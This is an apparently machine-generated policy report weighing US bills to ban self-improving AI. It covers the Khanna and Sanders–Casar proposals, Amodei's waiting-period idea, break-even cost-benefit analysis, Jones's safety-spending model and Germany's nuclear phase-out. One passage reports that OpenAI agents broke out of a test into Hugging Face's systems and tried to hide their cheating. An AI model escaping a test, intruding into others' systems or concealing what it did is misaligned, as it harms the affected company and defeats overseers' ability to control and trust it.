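# Weighing a Ban on Self-Improving AI: Known Costs against an Uncertain Catastrophe

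## The question and the bans now proposed

A ban on self-improving AI is a law or treaty that would stop companies and governments from using AI systems to make more capable AI systems. Members of the United States Congress proposed two such measures in September 2026. Legislators voting on either one must weigh two outcomes that are hard to compare. A ban would bring losses that economists can partly foresee, including delayed medical treatments, forgone income, and perhaps a lead for countries that pass no such law. Allowing the activity leaves some chance of a catastrophe, meaning here human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Informed people disagree widely about the size of that chance.

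### What a law could forbid

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better, with little or no human work. An AI system designs, trains and tests a successor. If the successor is better at AI research, it takes over and builds the next system in less time, or a better one in the same time. Human researchers also use each generation of tools to build the next, but their own speed hardly changes from year to year, which slows the whole process. Without them, the pace depends on how good the AI systems are at research and how much computing power they have for experiments.

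Companies already give their models part of this work, so a statute has to define how much is too much. Supporters of a ban describe current AI differently. Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, wants to ban "AI that can train itself" and calls it "something we don't have the capability to do right now", according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and his co-sponsor stated that models "can automate research to build smarter AI", in a press release that the Orlando Advocate published as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both statements can be true if Khanna means a loop with no people in it and Sanders means any substantial part of the work. The difference affects the cost of a ban, because a law against partial automation would take away tools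 that engineers use now, while a law against the closed loop would take away something that, according to Khanna, nobody has yet.

The narrowest ban would apply to programs that rewrite themselves by changing their own code, their goals or the controls that let people shut them down. A ban covering only goals and shutdown controls would probably restrict few useful products, because few need to be able to switch off their own safeguards. A ban on every change a system makes to its own workings would restrict more, since it could include software that keeps learning from its users. Both versions would leave a large gap, because neither would cover an AI system that writes the code for a separate, better model without changing itself.

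A law could instead forbid AI that automates AI research, whichever model the research improves. Existing products could stay on sale, and human researchers could keep building better ones. But the benefits of better AI, in medicine and elsewhere, would be delayed by however much time automation would have saved. Much depends on how much human involvement the law would require. If Congress forbade all use of AI in AI research, engineers would lose their coding assistants, but if it forbade only fully automated research, a company could comply by paying someone to approve each step without reading it.

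The broadest ban would cover any AI above a stated level of capability, whoever or whatever built it. Society would lose everything the forbidden systems would have done for as long as the ban lasted. Such a ban is also hard to write, because developers mostly find out what a model can do after they have trained it. Drafters therefore tend to set the limit by the amount of computing used in training instead.

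These targets only partly overlap. A superintelligent system that human engineers designed without AI help would break only a capability rule. A small model that designs slightly better small models would break a rule against automated research but stay far below any capability limit.

### The Khanna and Sanders–Casar bills

The proposals use the words "ban" and "pause" loosely. In this report, a ban forbids an activity indefinitely or until some condition is met, a pause forbids it for a stated time, and a limit allows it up to a stated speed, scale or risk.

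Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act is a ban in this sense. He gave a summary to the broadcaster CNBC, which reported on it on 28 September. According to Stan's *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (2026), the bill would forbid models that recursively self-improve and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Stan's account does not indicate a fixed ceiling on capability.

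The bill would also create a federal agency to license the training and deployment of frontier models, the most capable models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report to the agency, which would also regulate the advanced chips the laboratories use. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, and employees who disable safeguards or kill switches would face criminal penalties. Most of these duties would apply whether or not a company's models improve themselves, so any estimate of the bill's costs has to separate the ban from the licensing system around it. The Next Web, which published Stan's article, had not seen the bill's text, and no report of its introduction seems to have appeared by 4 December 2026.

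The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, is much broader. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, and would stop work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The sponsors changed their description of superintelligence during September. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their later release, which the Orlando Advocate carried, includes only systems that exceed human performance "across most domains" or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The earlier wording would cover an AI that was merely as good as a person at many things, which includes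 much of what the industry hopes to sell.

The bill would also ban systems short of superintelligence if they have "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the capacity to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, from the progressive news site Common Dreams. The bill therefore covers self-rewriting, automated research and capability together.

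Read literally, the clause on deception could cover existing models. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he told Roll Call and other reporters that he hopes the technology will bring "medical breakthroughs". How much of that medical progress the bill would allow depends on how the new department interprets the list of precursors.

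The House version's halt on advanced development would cover systems whose training took at least 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) computing operations, a threshold that the department's secretary would adjust every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the halt, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system (fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task) or deploy an unreleased one. Unless the text makes an exception, this would stop safety repairs to large models as well as improvements.

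The halt would end once the department was fully staffed and had issued its rules. Because it would end on a condition rather than a date, the measure is a ban as defined above, although its sponsors call it a pause. Its cost would depend heavily on how quickly an administration set up an agency it might not want.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies that did so could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explains this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve.

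Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, on 24 September, as The Standard records. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. MeriTalk reports that Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September, but his office's release of that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, announced only "forthcoming legislation", and Axios noted at the time that the full text was not yet out.

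Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both bills were still in committee after the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump could veto any bill that passes.

### Opposition, and a proposal to slow down

"We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," Trump said of "superintelligence" at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, according to Common Dreams. But in the same speech he announced that government documents would use "super intelligence" as the new name for AI in general. His words are therefore better evidence that he opposes restraining AI in general than that he has a considered view on systems that surpass human beings. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies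 release new models, though it includes measures on national security risks, according to The Standard.

He gives two reasons. The first is the growth that a ban would forgo, since he expects AI to be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". The second is rivalry with China. Roll Call quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins." Opponents of a purely American ban also argue that if Chinese laboratories carry on, such a ban would remove less of the danger and give away a lead.

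Supporters of a ban take the point about China seriously. Sanders points to the Cold War arms treaties that Ronald Reagan negotiated with a government he deeply distrusted. Khanna argues that Beijing has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI* reports that in early December he called again for "a global pause on RSI" (recursive self-improvement), with verification of what China does. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose chief executive testified at the same hearing, have drafted an international agreement of this sort. Khanna conceded that a comprehensive treaty "will not happen tomorrow". He also described losing the race to China as "an economic and national security nightmare", so he too sees serious harm in a ban that only one side keeps.

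Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stands between the two camps. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay of September 2026, he argued for slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes the legislation he outlined in a second part, published on 30 November. Companies would have to assess the risks before they train or internally deploy an advanced model. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it failed.

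The outline also contains a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Even if development between waits took no time, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. Whether this makes AI development safer depends on how much each generation improves on the last and whether testers can find dangerous faults during the wait.

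Amodei rejects anything stricter. He wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, which concerns how much danger a ban would remove; the benefits are great, which concerns what a ban would give up; and "it is possible to build AI safely", which concerns how likely the catastrophe is. A reader could accept any one of these and doubt the others. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe differently, but that leaves the decision with a company that makes its money from the technology. Casar replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." According to Common Dreams, AI safety experts argue that the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances.

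### Terms for the comparison

The costs and benefits of a ban are the differences between a future with the ban and the baseline, a future without it. Amodei says, for instance, that Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company did this without a law, so the resulting safety gains and product delays are part of the baseline, not effects of a ban. The dispute over China is also largely about the baseline. Any danger from Chinese laboratories that would exist whatever Congress did is present in both futures, so it can't be counted among the dangers an American ban would prevent.

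The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000, with nothing lost otherwise, has an expected value of minus $100. A legislator who goes by expected value calculates it for banning and for allowing self-improving AI, and picks the option with the higher value.

That calculation needs probabilities. A car insurer can estimate them by counting last year's crashes, and decision theorists call this a situation of risk. Under deep uncertainty, informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, the relevant model or the value of the outcomes. Self-improving AI seems to be a case of deep uncertainty. According to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, published in the Los Angeles Times, Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz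 endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill because he thinks that on the present path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Amodei, who also works at a leading laboratory, thinks people can build the technology safely. Neither of them has past cases from which to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

Congress could make two kinds of error. It could ban something safe, as a drug regulator does when it rejects a medicine that would have worked, or allow something dangerous, as when the regulator approves a medicine that kills. Changing the rule usually makes one error less likely and the other more likely. The long list of precursor traits in the Sanders–Casar bill raises the chance that the law forbids harmless systems, while Amodei's waiting period raises the chance that it allows a harmful one. Congress could repeal a mistaken ban, though that would not recover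 the lost years or bring back the patients who died waiting. If it allowed a system that caused human extinction or a permanent loss of control, the error could not be reversed at all.

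## Comparing expected costs: the break-even probability

A legislator who goes by expected value can weigh those two errors with four quantities. Call the probability of catastrophe without the ban p0 and the probability with it p1. L is the loss if the catastrophe happens and C is the cost of the ban, both in dollars. Without the ban, society faces an expected loss of p0 × L. With the ban, it faces p1 × L and also pays C. The ban is the cheaper choice if

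p0 × L > p1 × L + C,

or, after subtracting p1 × L from both sides,

(p0 − p1) × L > C.

The difference p0 − p1 is the risk reduction. Dividing by L shows that the ban has the lower expected cost only if this reduction exceeds C/L, the break-even risk reduction. Both are in percentage points, so a ban that lowered the probability of catastrophe from 10 percent to 9 percent would reduce the risk by one percentage point, even though it removed a tenth of the danger.

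This helps when nobody knows p0, because the legislator doesn't need to estimate it. She works out C/L and judges whether the ban would plausibly lower the probability of catastrophe by more than that. Suppose C/L is 0.1 percentage points. If p0 is 10 percent, the ban has to remove only a hundredth of the danger. If p0 is 1 percent, it has to remove a tenth, and if p0 is 0.1 percent, it has to remove all of it. Anyone who thinks p0 is even lower should vote against the ban, however well it would work. Two people whose estimates of p0 differ by a factor of ten can therefore vote the same way.

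The risk reduction can also be negative. If a ban moved the research to less careful developers, p1 would be higher than p0, and a larger L would make the ban look worse. Both probabilities must also cover the same span of years. A ban that delayed a catastrophe from year five to year fifteen would look highly effective over ten years, but over twenty years the catastrophe would still happen, and the ban would have gained people only ten more years of life.

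### How regulators use the test

American agencies already use this calculation when they can't quantify a rule's benefits. In its guidance, the White House budget office tells them to work out how small the unmeasured benefits could be before the rule's costs exceed its total benefits. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 headed the White House office that reviews federal regulations, defends the method and lists dozens of uses in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014).

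One example is a Coast Guard rule on card readers that check the identity of port workers. It would cost $26.5 million a year, and the average terrorist attack it might prevent would cost about $3.5 billion. The rule therefore breaks even if it prevents one such attack every 131 years. The Department of Homeland Security made the same calculation for limits on sales of ammonium nitrate, which the Oklahoma City bombers used in 1995. It valued the 168 deaths at $6 million each, added the cost of replacing the building and other direct expenses, and estimated the bombing's total cost at $1.35 billion. At $95.5 million a year, the rule would have to prevent one attack of that size every 14 years to break even.

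Sunstein thinks the method works best when an agency can set a lower or upper bound on the benefits. If even the lowest plausible benefit exceeds the cost, the exact amount doesn't matter. If the agency can't set a useful bound, it can compare the benefit with something to which it has already assigned a monetary value. It would be odd, for instance, to value a modest improvement in a river above a human life. If neither approach is possible, the agency can only state what would have to be true for the rule to be worthwhile. Sunstein considers even that useful, since other people can then dispute the assumptions and revise them later. But he accepts that an agency that goes ahead on this basis is relying on a hunch or choosing caution.

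Sunstein's example of a financial rule is the closest to AI. The rule costs up to $5 billion and would make a financial meltdown less likely by an unknown amount. Estimates of the damage from a meltdown run from $150 billion to $51 trillion. At the bottom of that range, the rule has to lower the probability by one in thirty, or 3.3 percentage points, to break even, which Sunstein agrees seems high for a single rule. At the top, a reduction of a hundredth of a percentage point is enough. When L is this uncertain, so is the threshold. Sunstein concedes that in some cases no useful break-even analysis may be possible. He still rejects a general presumption against regulating in such cases, because the benefits could be very large. He points out that people sensibly buy insurance without knowing the odds.

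Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, is more doubtful. Agencies use break-even analysis because they can't estimate a risk, and in *Breaking Bad?*, Farber (2014) questions whether they are any better at setting upper and lower limits for it. Agencies failed to foresee that terrorists might fly airliners into buildings or that a tsunami might cause a nuclear meltdown. Years without an accident can persuade officials that there is no danger, and members of a close group tend to confirm one another's opinions. Most of the biases he lists lead people to underestimate disasters, but confirmation bias also affects people who favor regulation, so a group convinced that AI will kill everyone could set its lower limit too high.

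Farber also warns against asking only whether the harm will more likely than not exceed the break-even point. Suppose a legislator sees an 80 percent chance that a ban would achieve nothing and a 20 percent chance that it would cut the risk by one percentage point. The expected risk reduction is still 0.2 percentage points, which would pass a threshold of 0.1. She should compare the threshold with this average rather than the most likely result, and the average must include any chance that the ban does harm.

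In the Coast Guard case, an official can compare "one attack every 131 years" with the record of past attacks. Farber (2022) points out in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that runaway AI has no such record. A legislator can use the threshold to see how large the reduction in risk must be, but she still has to find reasons to think a ban would achieve it. Richard Revesz, another legal scholar, sees a risk that agencies will skip that work. In *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits* (2014), he welcomes break-even analysis as long as it doesn't draw effort away from measuring benefits.

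Leaving out uncertain benefits also causes problems. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting dollar values on the health benefits of its air pollution rules while it looked for other methods, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). The agency said the old figures suggested more certainty than it had. Critics replied that it had in effect valued a human life at zero. A break-even figure avoids both complaints because it requires no estimate of the benefit and doesn't leave a blank that readers may take for zero.

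### A ban costing 1 or 5 percent of GDP

Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone in the United States, about 340 million people. Agencies evaluate safety rules using the value of a statistical life, the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death divided by the size of the cut. Sunstein reports that people will pay about $90 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, which implies a value of $9 million per life. If we round this up to $10 million, L is 340 million times that, or $3.4 quadrillion.

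Suppose also that the ban costs 1 percent of GDP, or $310 billion, every year for ten years. C is then $3.1 trillion, with no discount for later years. The ban breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by C/L, which is 3.1 trillion divided by 3,400 trillion, or about 0.09 percentage points (1 in 1,100). If the ban costs 5 percent of GDP a year, C is $15.5 trillion and the threshold rises to about 0.46 percentage points (1 in 220).

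In the 1 percent case, a ban would cost $3.1 trillion over the ten years, a tenth of what the country produces in a year. That is about $9,100 per American, or $2.50 a day. Sunstein warns that dividing a cost into units this small can disguise an expensive rule.

The example also assumes that the cost stays at 1 percent. If the ban took one percentage point off economic growth every year, the loss would be about 1 percent of GDP in the first year and 10 percent in the tenth. The total loss over the ten years would be about five and a half times as large, and the threshold would rise to about half a percent.

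The comparison should count deaths caused by a ban as well as deaths in a catastrophe. At $10 million per life, $3.1 trillion is equivalent to 310,000 lives. If delays to new medicines caused 31,000 American deaths a year for ten years, C would double, and so would the threshold. Some of the benefits lost to a ban may also be hard to foresee. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI, points out that removing a worst case can also remove large benefits or potential "miracles".

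L is a rough estimate too. It leaves out everyone outside the United States, so it is too low for a legislator who cares about them. It also assumes that everyone dies, but people might survive a permanent loss of control over AI, and no agency has set a monetary value on that outcome.

### Jones's estimate for safety spending

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) is the most direct attempt to apply these methods to AI. It starts with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in lost economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that high, so the economist Charles Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. He admits that the comparison is loose, since the pandemic was short and nobody established that 4 percent was the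 right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he used a mortality rate of 0.44 percent and estimated that people would give up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

His rough calculation for AI uses the same $10 million value of life as the example above, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which he puts at $85,000. If the danger arrives once in the next 10 to 20 years, people might pay 5 to 10 percent of their income each year to remove it completely. They should pay less if the money removes only part of it.

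To allow for that, Jones builds a model in which a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period (ten years in the main case), AI either kills everyone or doesn't. Spending more on safety lowers the probability of extinction but leaves less to consume in the meantime. Spending is at the best level when another dollar of safety is worth as much as the consumption it replaces.

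The result depends on how well the spending works, and Jones assumes this instead of estimating it from data. In the main case the initial risk is 1 percent, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If S is total spending in years of GDP, the remaining risk in percent is therefore

0.5 + 0.5 × (1/2)^S.

Spending one year's worth of GDP on safety cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and spending a second cuts it to 0.625 percent. In his main case, which gives no weight to future generations, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for the ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67 percent. He then changes one assumption at a time.

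| Assumption | Best spending, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20 percent of the risk | 5.9 |
| Money can remove at most 80 percent of the risk | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5 |
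| Value of a statistical life of $5 million | 8.3 |
| Value of a statistical life of $15 million | 20.2 |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9 |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. When he allowed initial risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

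These results are hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones starts from. In the main case, each person gives up 15.8 percent of $85,000 for ten years, or about $134,000. In return, the risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per statistical life. The spending therefore costs about four times as much as the benefit is worth. The discrepancy seems to come from the units of time in the March 2025 version of the model. Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates the reduction in risk, but he appears to count only one year of lost consumption as the cost. If the model counts all ten years of lost consumption, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero.

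His rough calculation doesn't have this problem, and it gives a more modest answer. On his assumptions about effectiveness, spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years would lower a 1 percent risk by about 0.03 percentage points, less than the 0.09 needed to break even. The same spending would be justified if the initial risk were above roughly 2.7 percent, or if it reduced the risk considerably more than he assumes. Jones repeats in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most of his scenarios. That may be right, but it requires a higher risk or more effective spending than he assumes in his main case.

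Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it less dangerous, not whether to ban it. His assumptions about how effective that spending would be can't be carried over to a ban, whose effect depends on what it forbids, whether companies obey it and whether other countries join. A ban's cost may not indicate how much danger it would remove.

The benefits of AI also change sides. If AI makes people richer, their survival is worth more, and Jones counts this as a reason to spend more on safety. Under a ban, people would lose some of that income or wait longer for it, so it becomes part of C. (An earlier growth model of his weighs it directly against the risk of extinction.)

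A ban that costs 1 percent of GDP might pass the break-even test against doing nothing and still do less good than spending the same $310 billion a year on safety research. A legislator should therefore also compare the ban with the other things the country could do at the same cost.

### Small risks and the death of everyone

Both calculations depend on the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from choices about small risks, such as the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. The evidence is noisy even for these risks, partly because, as Sunstein notes, a car worker may not know how dangerous his factory is. Applying the resulting values to human extinction is a large extrapolation. Someone who pays $90 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death has not agreed to die for $9 million. And $3.4 quadrillion is about 110 years of American GDP, more than any country could pay.

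One answer to part of this objection is that the break-even test never requires anyone to pay L. In the 1 percent example, each person pays $9,100 over ten years for a cut in risk of 1 in 1,100. That cut is about 90 times larger than the one Sunstein mentions, but it is still small, and most people could afford the $9,100. The method becomes less reliable as the cuts get larger. At $10 million per statistical life, a ten-percentage-point cut in risk would be worth $1 million to each person, and few people have that much. The standard figure therefore overstates what people could pay for a ban that would remove a very large danger.

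Valuing the loss is harder if everyone dies at once. The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay to protect themselves. Agencies leave out the grief of families and friends, which Sunstein considers a gap. Extinction would leave nobody to grieve, so on that count it might be less bad than the same number of separate deaths. But it would prevent every later generation from existing. In Jones's model, counting a single future generation as large as the present one triples the value of survival. People who care only about those now alive would leave future generations out. Even then, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, whom Jones cites, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending against catastrophes.

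No survey or wage study can settle what the loss of humanity is worth, but trying other values shows how large an error would change the decision. The US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million per statistical life, which would lower the two thresholds to 0.06 and 0.32 percentage points. If the true value were only $1 million, they would rise to 0.9 and 4.6. A legislator who expects a ban to cut the risk by one percentage point would still narrowly accept the cheaper ban at $1 million. She would accept the more expensive one at $10 million but not at $1 million.

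### Whether certain costs deserve extra weight

The formula already accounts for the catastrophe's uncertainty, since a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing L counts for only a thousandth of L. Some people would give more weight to C because society would certainly bear it, while the catastrophe might never happen. That would count the catastrophe's improbability twice, so extra weight for certainty needs a separate reason. If a legislator gave certain costs double weight, the thresholds would double, to about 0.18 and 0.91 percentage points.

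People treat certainty as special. The French economist Maurice Allais showed this in 1953 with two choices, simplified here. In the first, a person can have $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. In the second, the person can have an 11 percent chance of $1 million or a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Here many people choose the chance of $5 million.

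The two answers conflict. Both options in the first choice include an 89 percent chance of $1 million, and replacing that chance with nothing in both options produces the second choice. A part that both options share seems to give no reason to prefer either one, so replacing it shouldn't affect the ranking. The conflict remains even if a second million matters less than the first. If one multiplies values by probabilities, no way of valuing the sums makes both the certain million better in the first choice and the chance of $5 million better in the second.

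Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the certainty effect in 1979 and found that it reverses for losses. In their study, 80 percent of people chose a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds over an 80 percent chance of gaining 4,000. But 92 percent chose an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 over a certain loss of 3,000, although the average loss from the gamble was larger. A legislator who sees a ban as a sure loss and self-improving AI as a gamble would likewise lean toward the gamble. Farber lists this among the reasons officials may reject measures that reduce risk.

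However, this pull depends on how the ban is described. If supporters presented it as a way to keep what people already have, the gamble would look less attractive. A legislator who changes her vote because someone describes the same outcomes differently is showing a bias, which should not count in the comparison.

Some people understand the conflict in Allais's choices and stand by their answers anyway. Some of them would bitterly regret throwing away a certain fortune, and they can count that regret as a harm when they value the outcome. Others care about how badly a gamble could turn out as well as about its average. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends this attitude as rational in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). But it doesn't justify giving extra weight to the cost of a ban. The worst outcome here is the catastrophe, so if a ban makes it less likely, this attitude gives a person more reason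 to support the ban than the formula does.

A better reason to favor the known cost is that people may trust its estimate more. Economists can study what earlier restrictions cost, while any figure for p0 − p1 rests largely on judgment. Multiplying by a probability accounts for how large it is, but not for how much people trust the estimate. But C is uncertain too, because a halt with no fixed end date, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, could last one year or ten.

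## What restrictions cost and how the costs are measured

The figures of 1 and 5 percent of GDP in the examples above were assumptions. To replace them with an estimate, a legislator has to list what a ban on self-improving AI would take away and ask how each loss could be measured. The main losses are the expense of compliance and enforcement, lower productivity, slower progress in science and medicine, and less freedom for researchers.

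The costs of compliance and enforcement are the easiest to estimate. Under Khanna's bill, companies would pay for licenses, auditors and insurance, and taxpayers would pay for the new agency. These costs would begin when the law took effect, and officials could predict them from what similar agencies and insurers charge. They would probably be small. If the agency spent $1 billion a year, that would be about one three-hundredth of the $310 billion a year in the cheaper example.

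Lost productivity is harder to measure. If the law stopped engineers at AI companies from using coding assistants, their work would slow down at once, and their employers could tell by how much. But most of the productivity that opponents of a ban have in mind would come from systems that nobody has built yet. The same is true of new medicines. Deaths among patients left without treatment could be the largest cost of a ban, and they matter greatly to how long a delay is worth accepting. Estimating how many there would be requires predicting when self-improving AI would arrive, how much faster it would find drugs, and how long clinical trials would take anyway.

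The loss of liberty is certain and has no market price. A scientist who could go to prison for running an experiment is less free from the day the law passes, whether or not the experiment would have worked. A legislator can still use the break-even method to weigh this loss. Suppose the ban's other costs total $3.1 trillion, and it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth $6.8 trillion on the earlier assumptions. The ban would then be worth passing unless she valued the lost freedom at more than $3.7 trillion, or about $10,900 per American.

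### The benefits and the danger depend on the same forecast

The cures a ban would delay and the catastrophe it might prevent both depend on how capable AI would become if it did its own research. Automated research might speed up progress only slightly, because experiments still need time and computing power. In that case, a ban would delay few cures and prevent little harm. If automated research works as well as its developers hope, a ban would prevent large benefits, but it would also prevent systems powerful enough to be dangerous.

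Suppose there is an even chance that automated research works well. If it does, a ban costs $6 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.4 percentage points. If it doesn't, the ban costs $0.2 trillion and doesn't change the risk. The expected cost is $3.1 trillion, which gives a threshold of 0.09 percentage points. The expected risk reduction is 0.2 points, about twice the threshold. A skeptic might put the chance that automated research works well at only one in four. That lowers the expected cost to $1.65 trillion and the threshold to about 0.05 points, but it also lowers the expected risk reduction to 0.1 points, which is still about twice the threshold.

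So doubt about whether the technology will work lowers both sides of the comparison by nearly the same proportion. The answer changes if someone combines an optimist's figure for lost cures with a skeptic's figure for the danger, or the reverse, and people on either side of the debate may be tempted to do this. Someone can still consistently expect large benefits and little danger. Amodei thinks powerful AI can be made safe, and if he is right, a ban would cost the full $6 trillion and achieve very little. The most important disagreement is therefore about how dangerous self-improving AI would be if it worked.

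### Existing tools and future progress

A law against fully automated research would leave today's AI products on sale, so its cost would start near zero and grow as the economy diverged from what it would have been without the ban. A law that took existing models off the market, as the Sanders–Casar bill might, would impose its full cost on the first day. The total value of what AI now does for the economy is an estimate of the cost of a ban only if the ban is of this second kind.

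Economists can measure what existing tools contribute, but the result depends on what they count. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 on research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent. Software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. The estimated cost of withdrawing these tools would therefore be up to six times as high if output were measured by coding activity instead of releases.

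There are several possible reasons for the gap. Programmers still have to review and test code before releasing it, and AI may have sped up the writing more than the checking. New products also take time to find users. And companies write a lot of software for their own use, which counts of releases and downloads may miss, so the true contribution could be larger than 30 percent. These results are for tools that people use now, so they are limited evidence about a system that could run a research program by itself, though they do suggest that faster work on one step may not speed up the whole process by as much.

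### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Past restrictions on other technologies show how economists measure such costs. Germany's closure of its nuclear power stations is one of the best-documented cases. Germany's 17 reactors supplied roughly a quarter of its electricity before March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. After large protests, the German government closed eight reactors within months and decided to close the rest by 2022. Ten of the 17 had shut by the end of 2017.

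The closures are useful to economists because they followed from public fear and politics, not from any change in how German reactors performed. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated how the electricity system would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They used hourly data on demand, weather, fuel prices and power plant output to train a machine learning program to predict how much each plant would produce under given conditions. They then compared its predictions for Germany with and without the closures, rather than comparing Germany with another country.

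Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, gives their results for 2017, in terawatt-hours:

| Source | With closures | Without closures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 | −53.2 |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 | +28.5 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160.4 | 154.3 | +6.1 |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 | +8.2 |
| Oil | 11.1 | 10.7 | +0.4 |
| Net imports | −17.2 | −27.4 | +10.2 |

Coal replaced about two thirds of the lost nuclear output. Germany exported more electricity than it imported in both cases, so the rise in net imports means it sold less abroad.

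The extra coal caused most of the harm. In the working paper, Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from deaths due to air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reports that they put the benefits at $2 billion a year at most, mainly from avoided accidents and less nuclear waste. The closures also added 36.3 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, which they valued at $1.8 billion.

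In the 2022 journal version, Jarvis and his co-authors lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, or about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of German GDP. Most of that cost still comes from pollution deaths. They conclude that a policymaker would have to considerably overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

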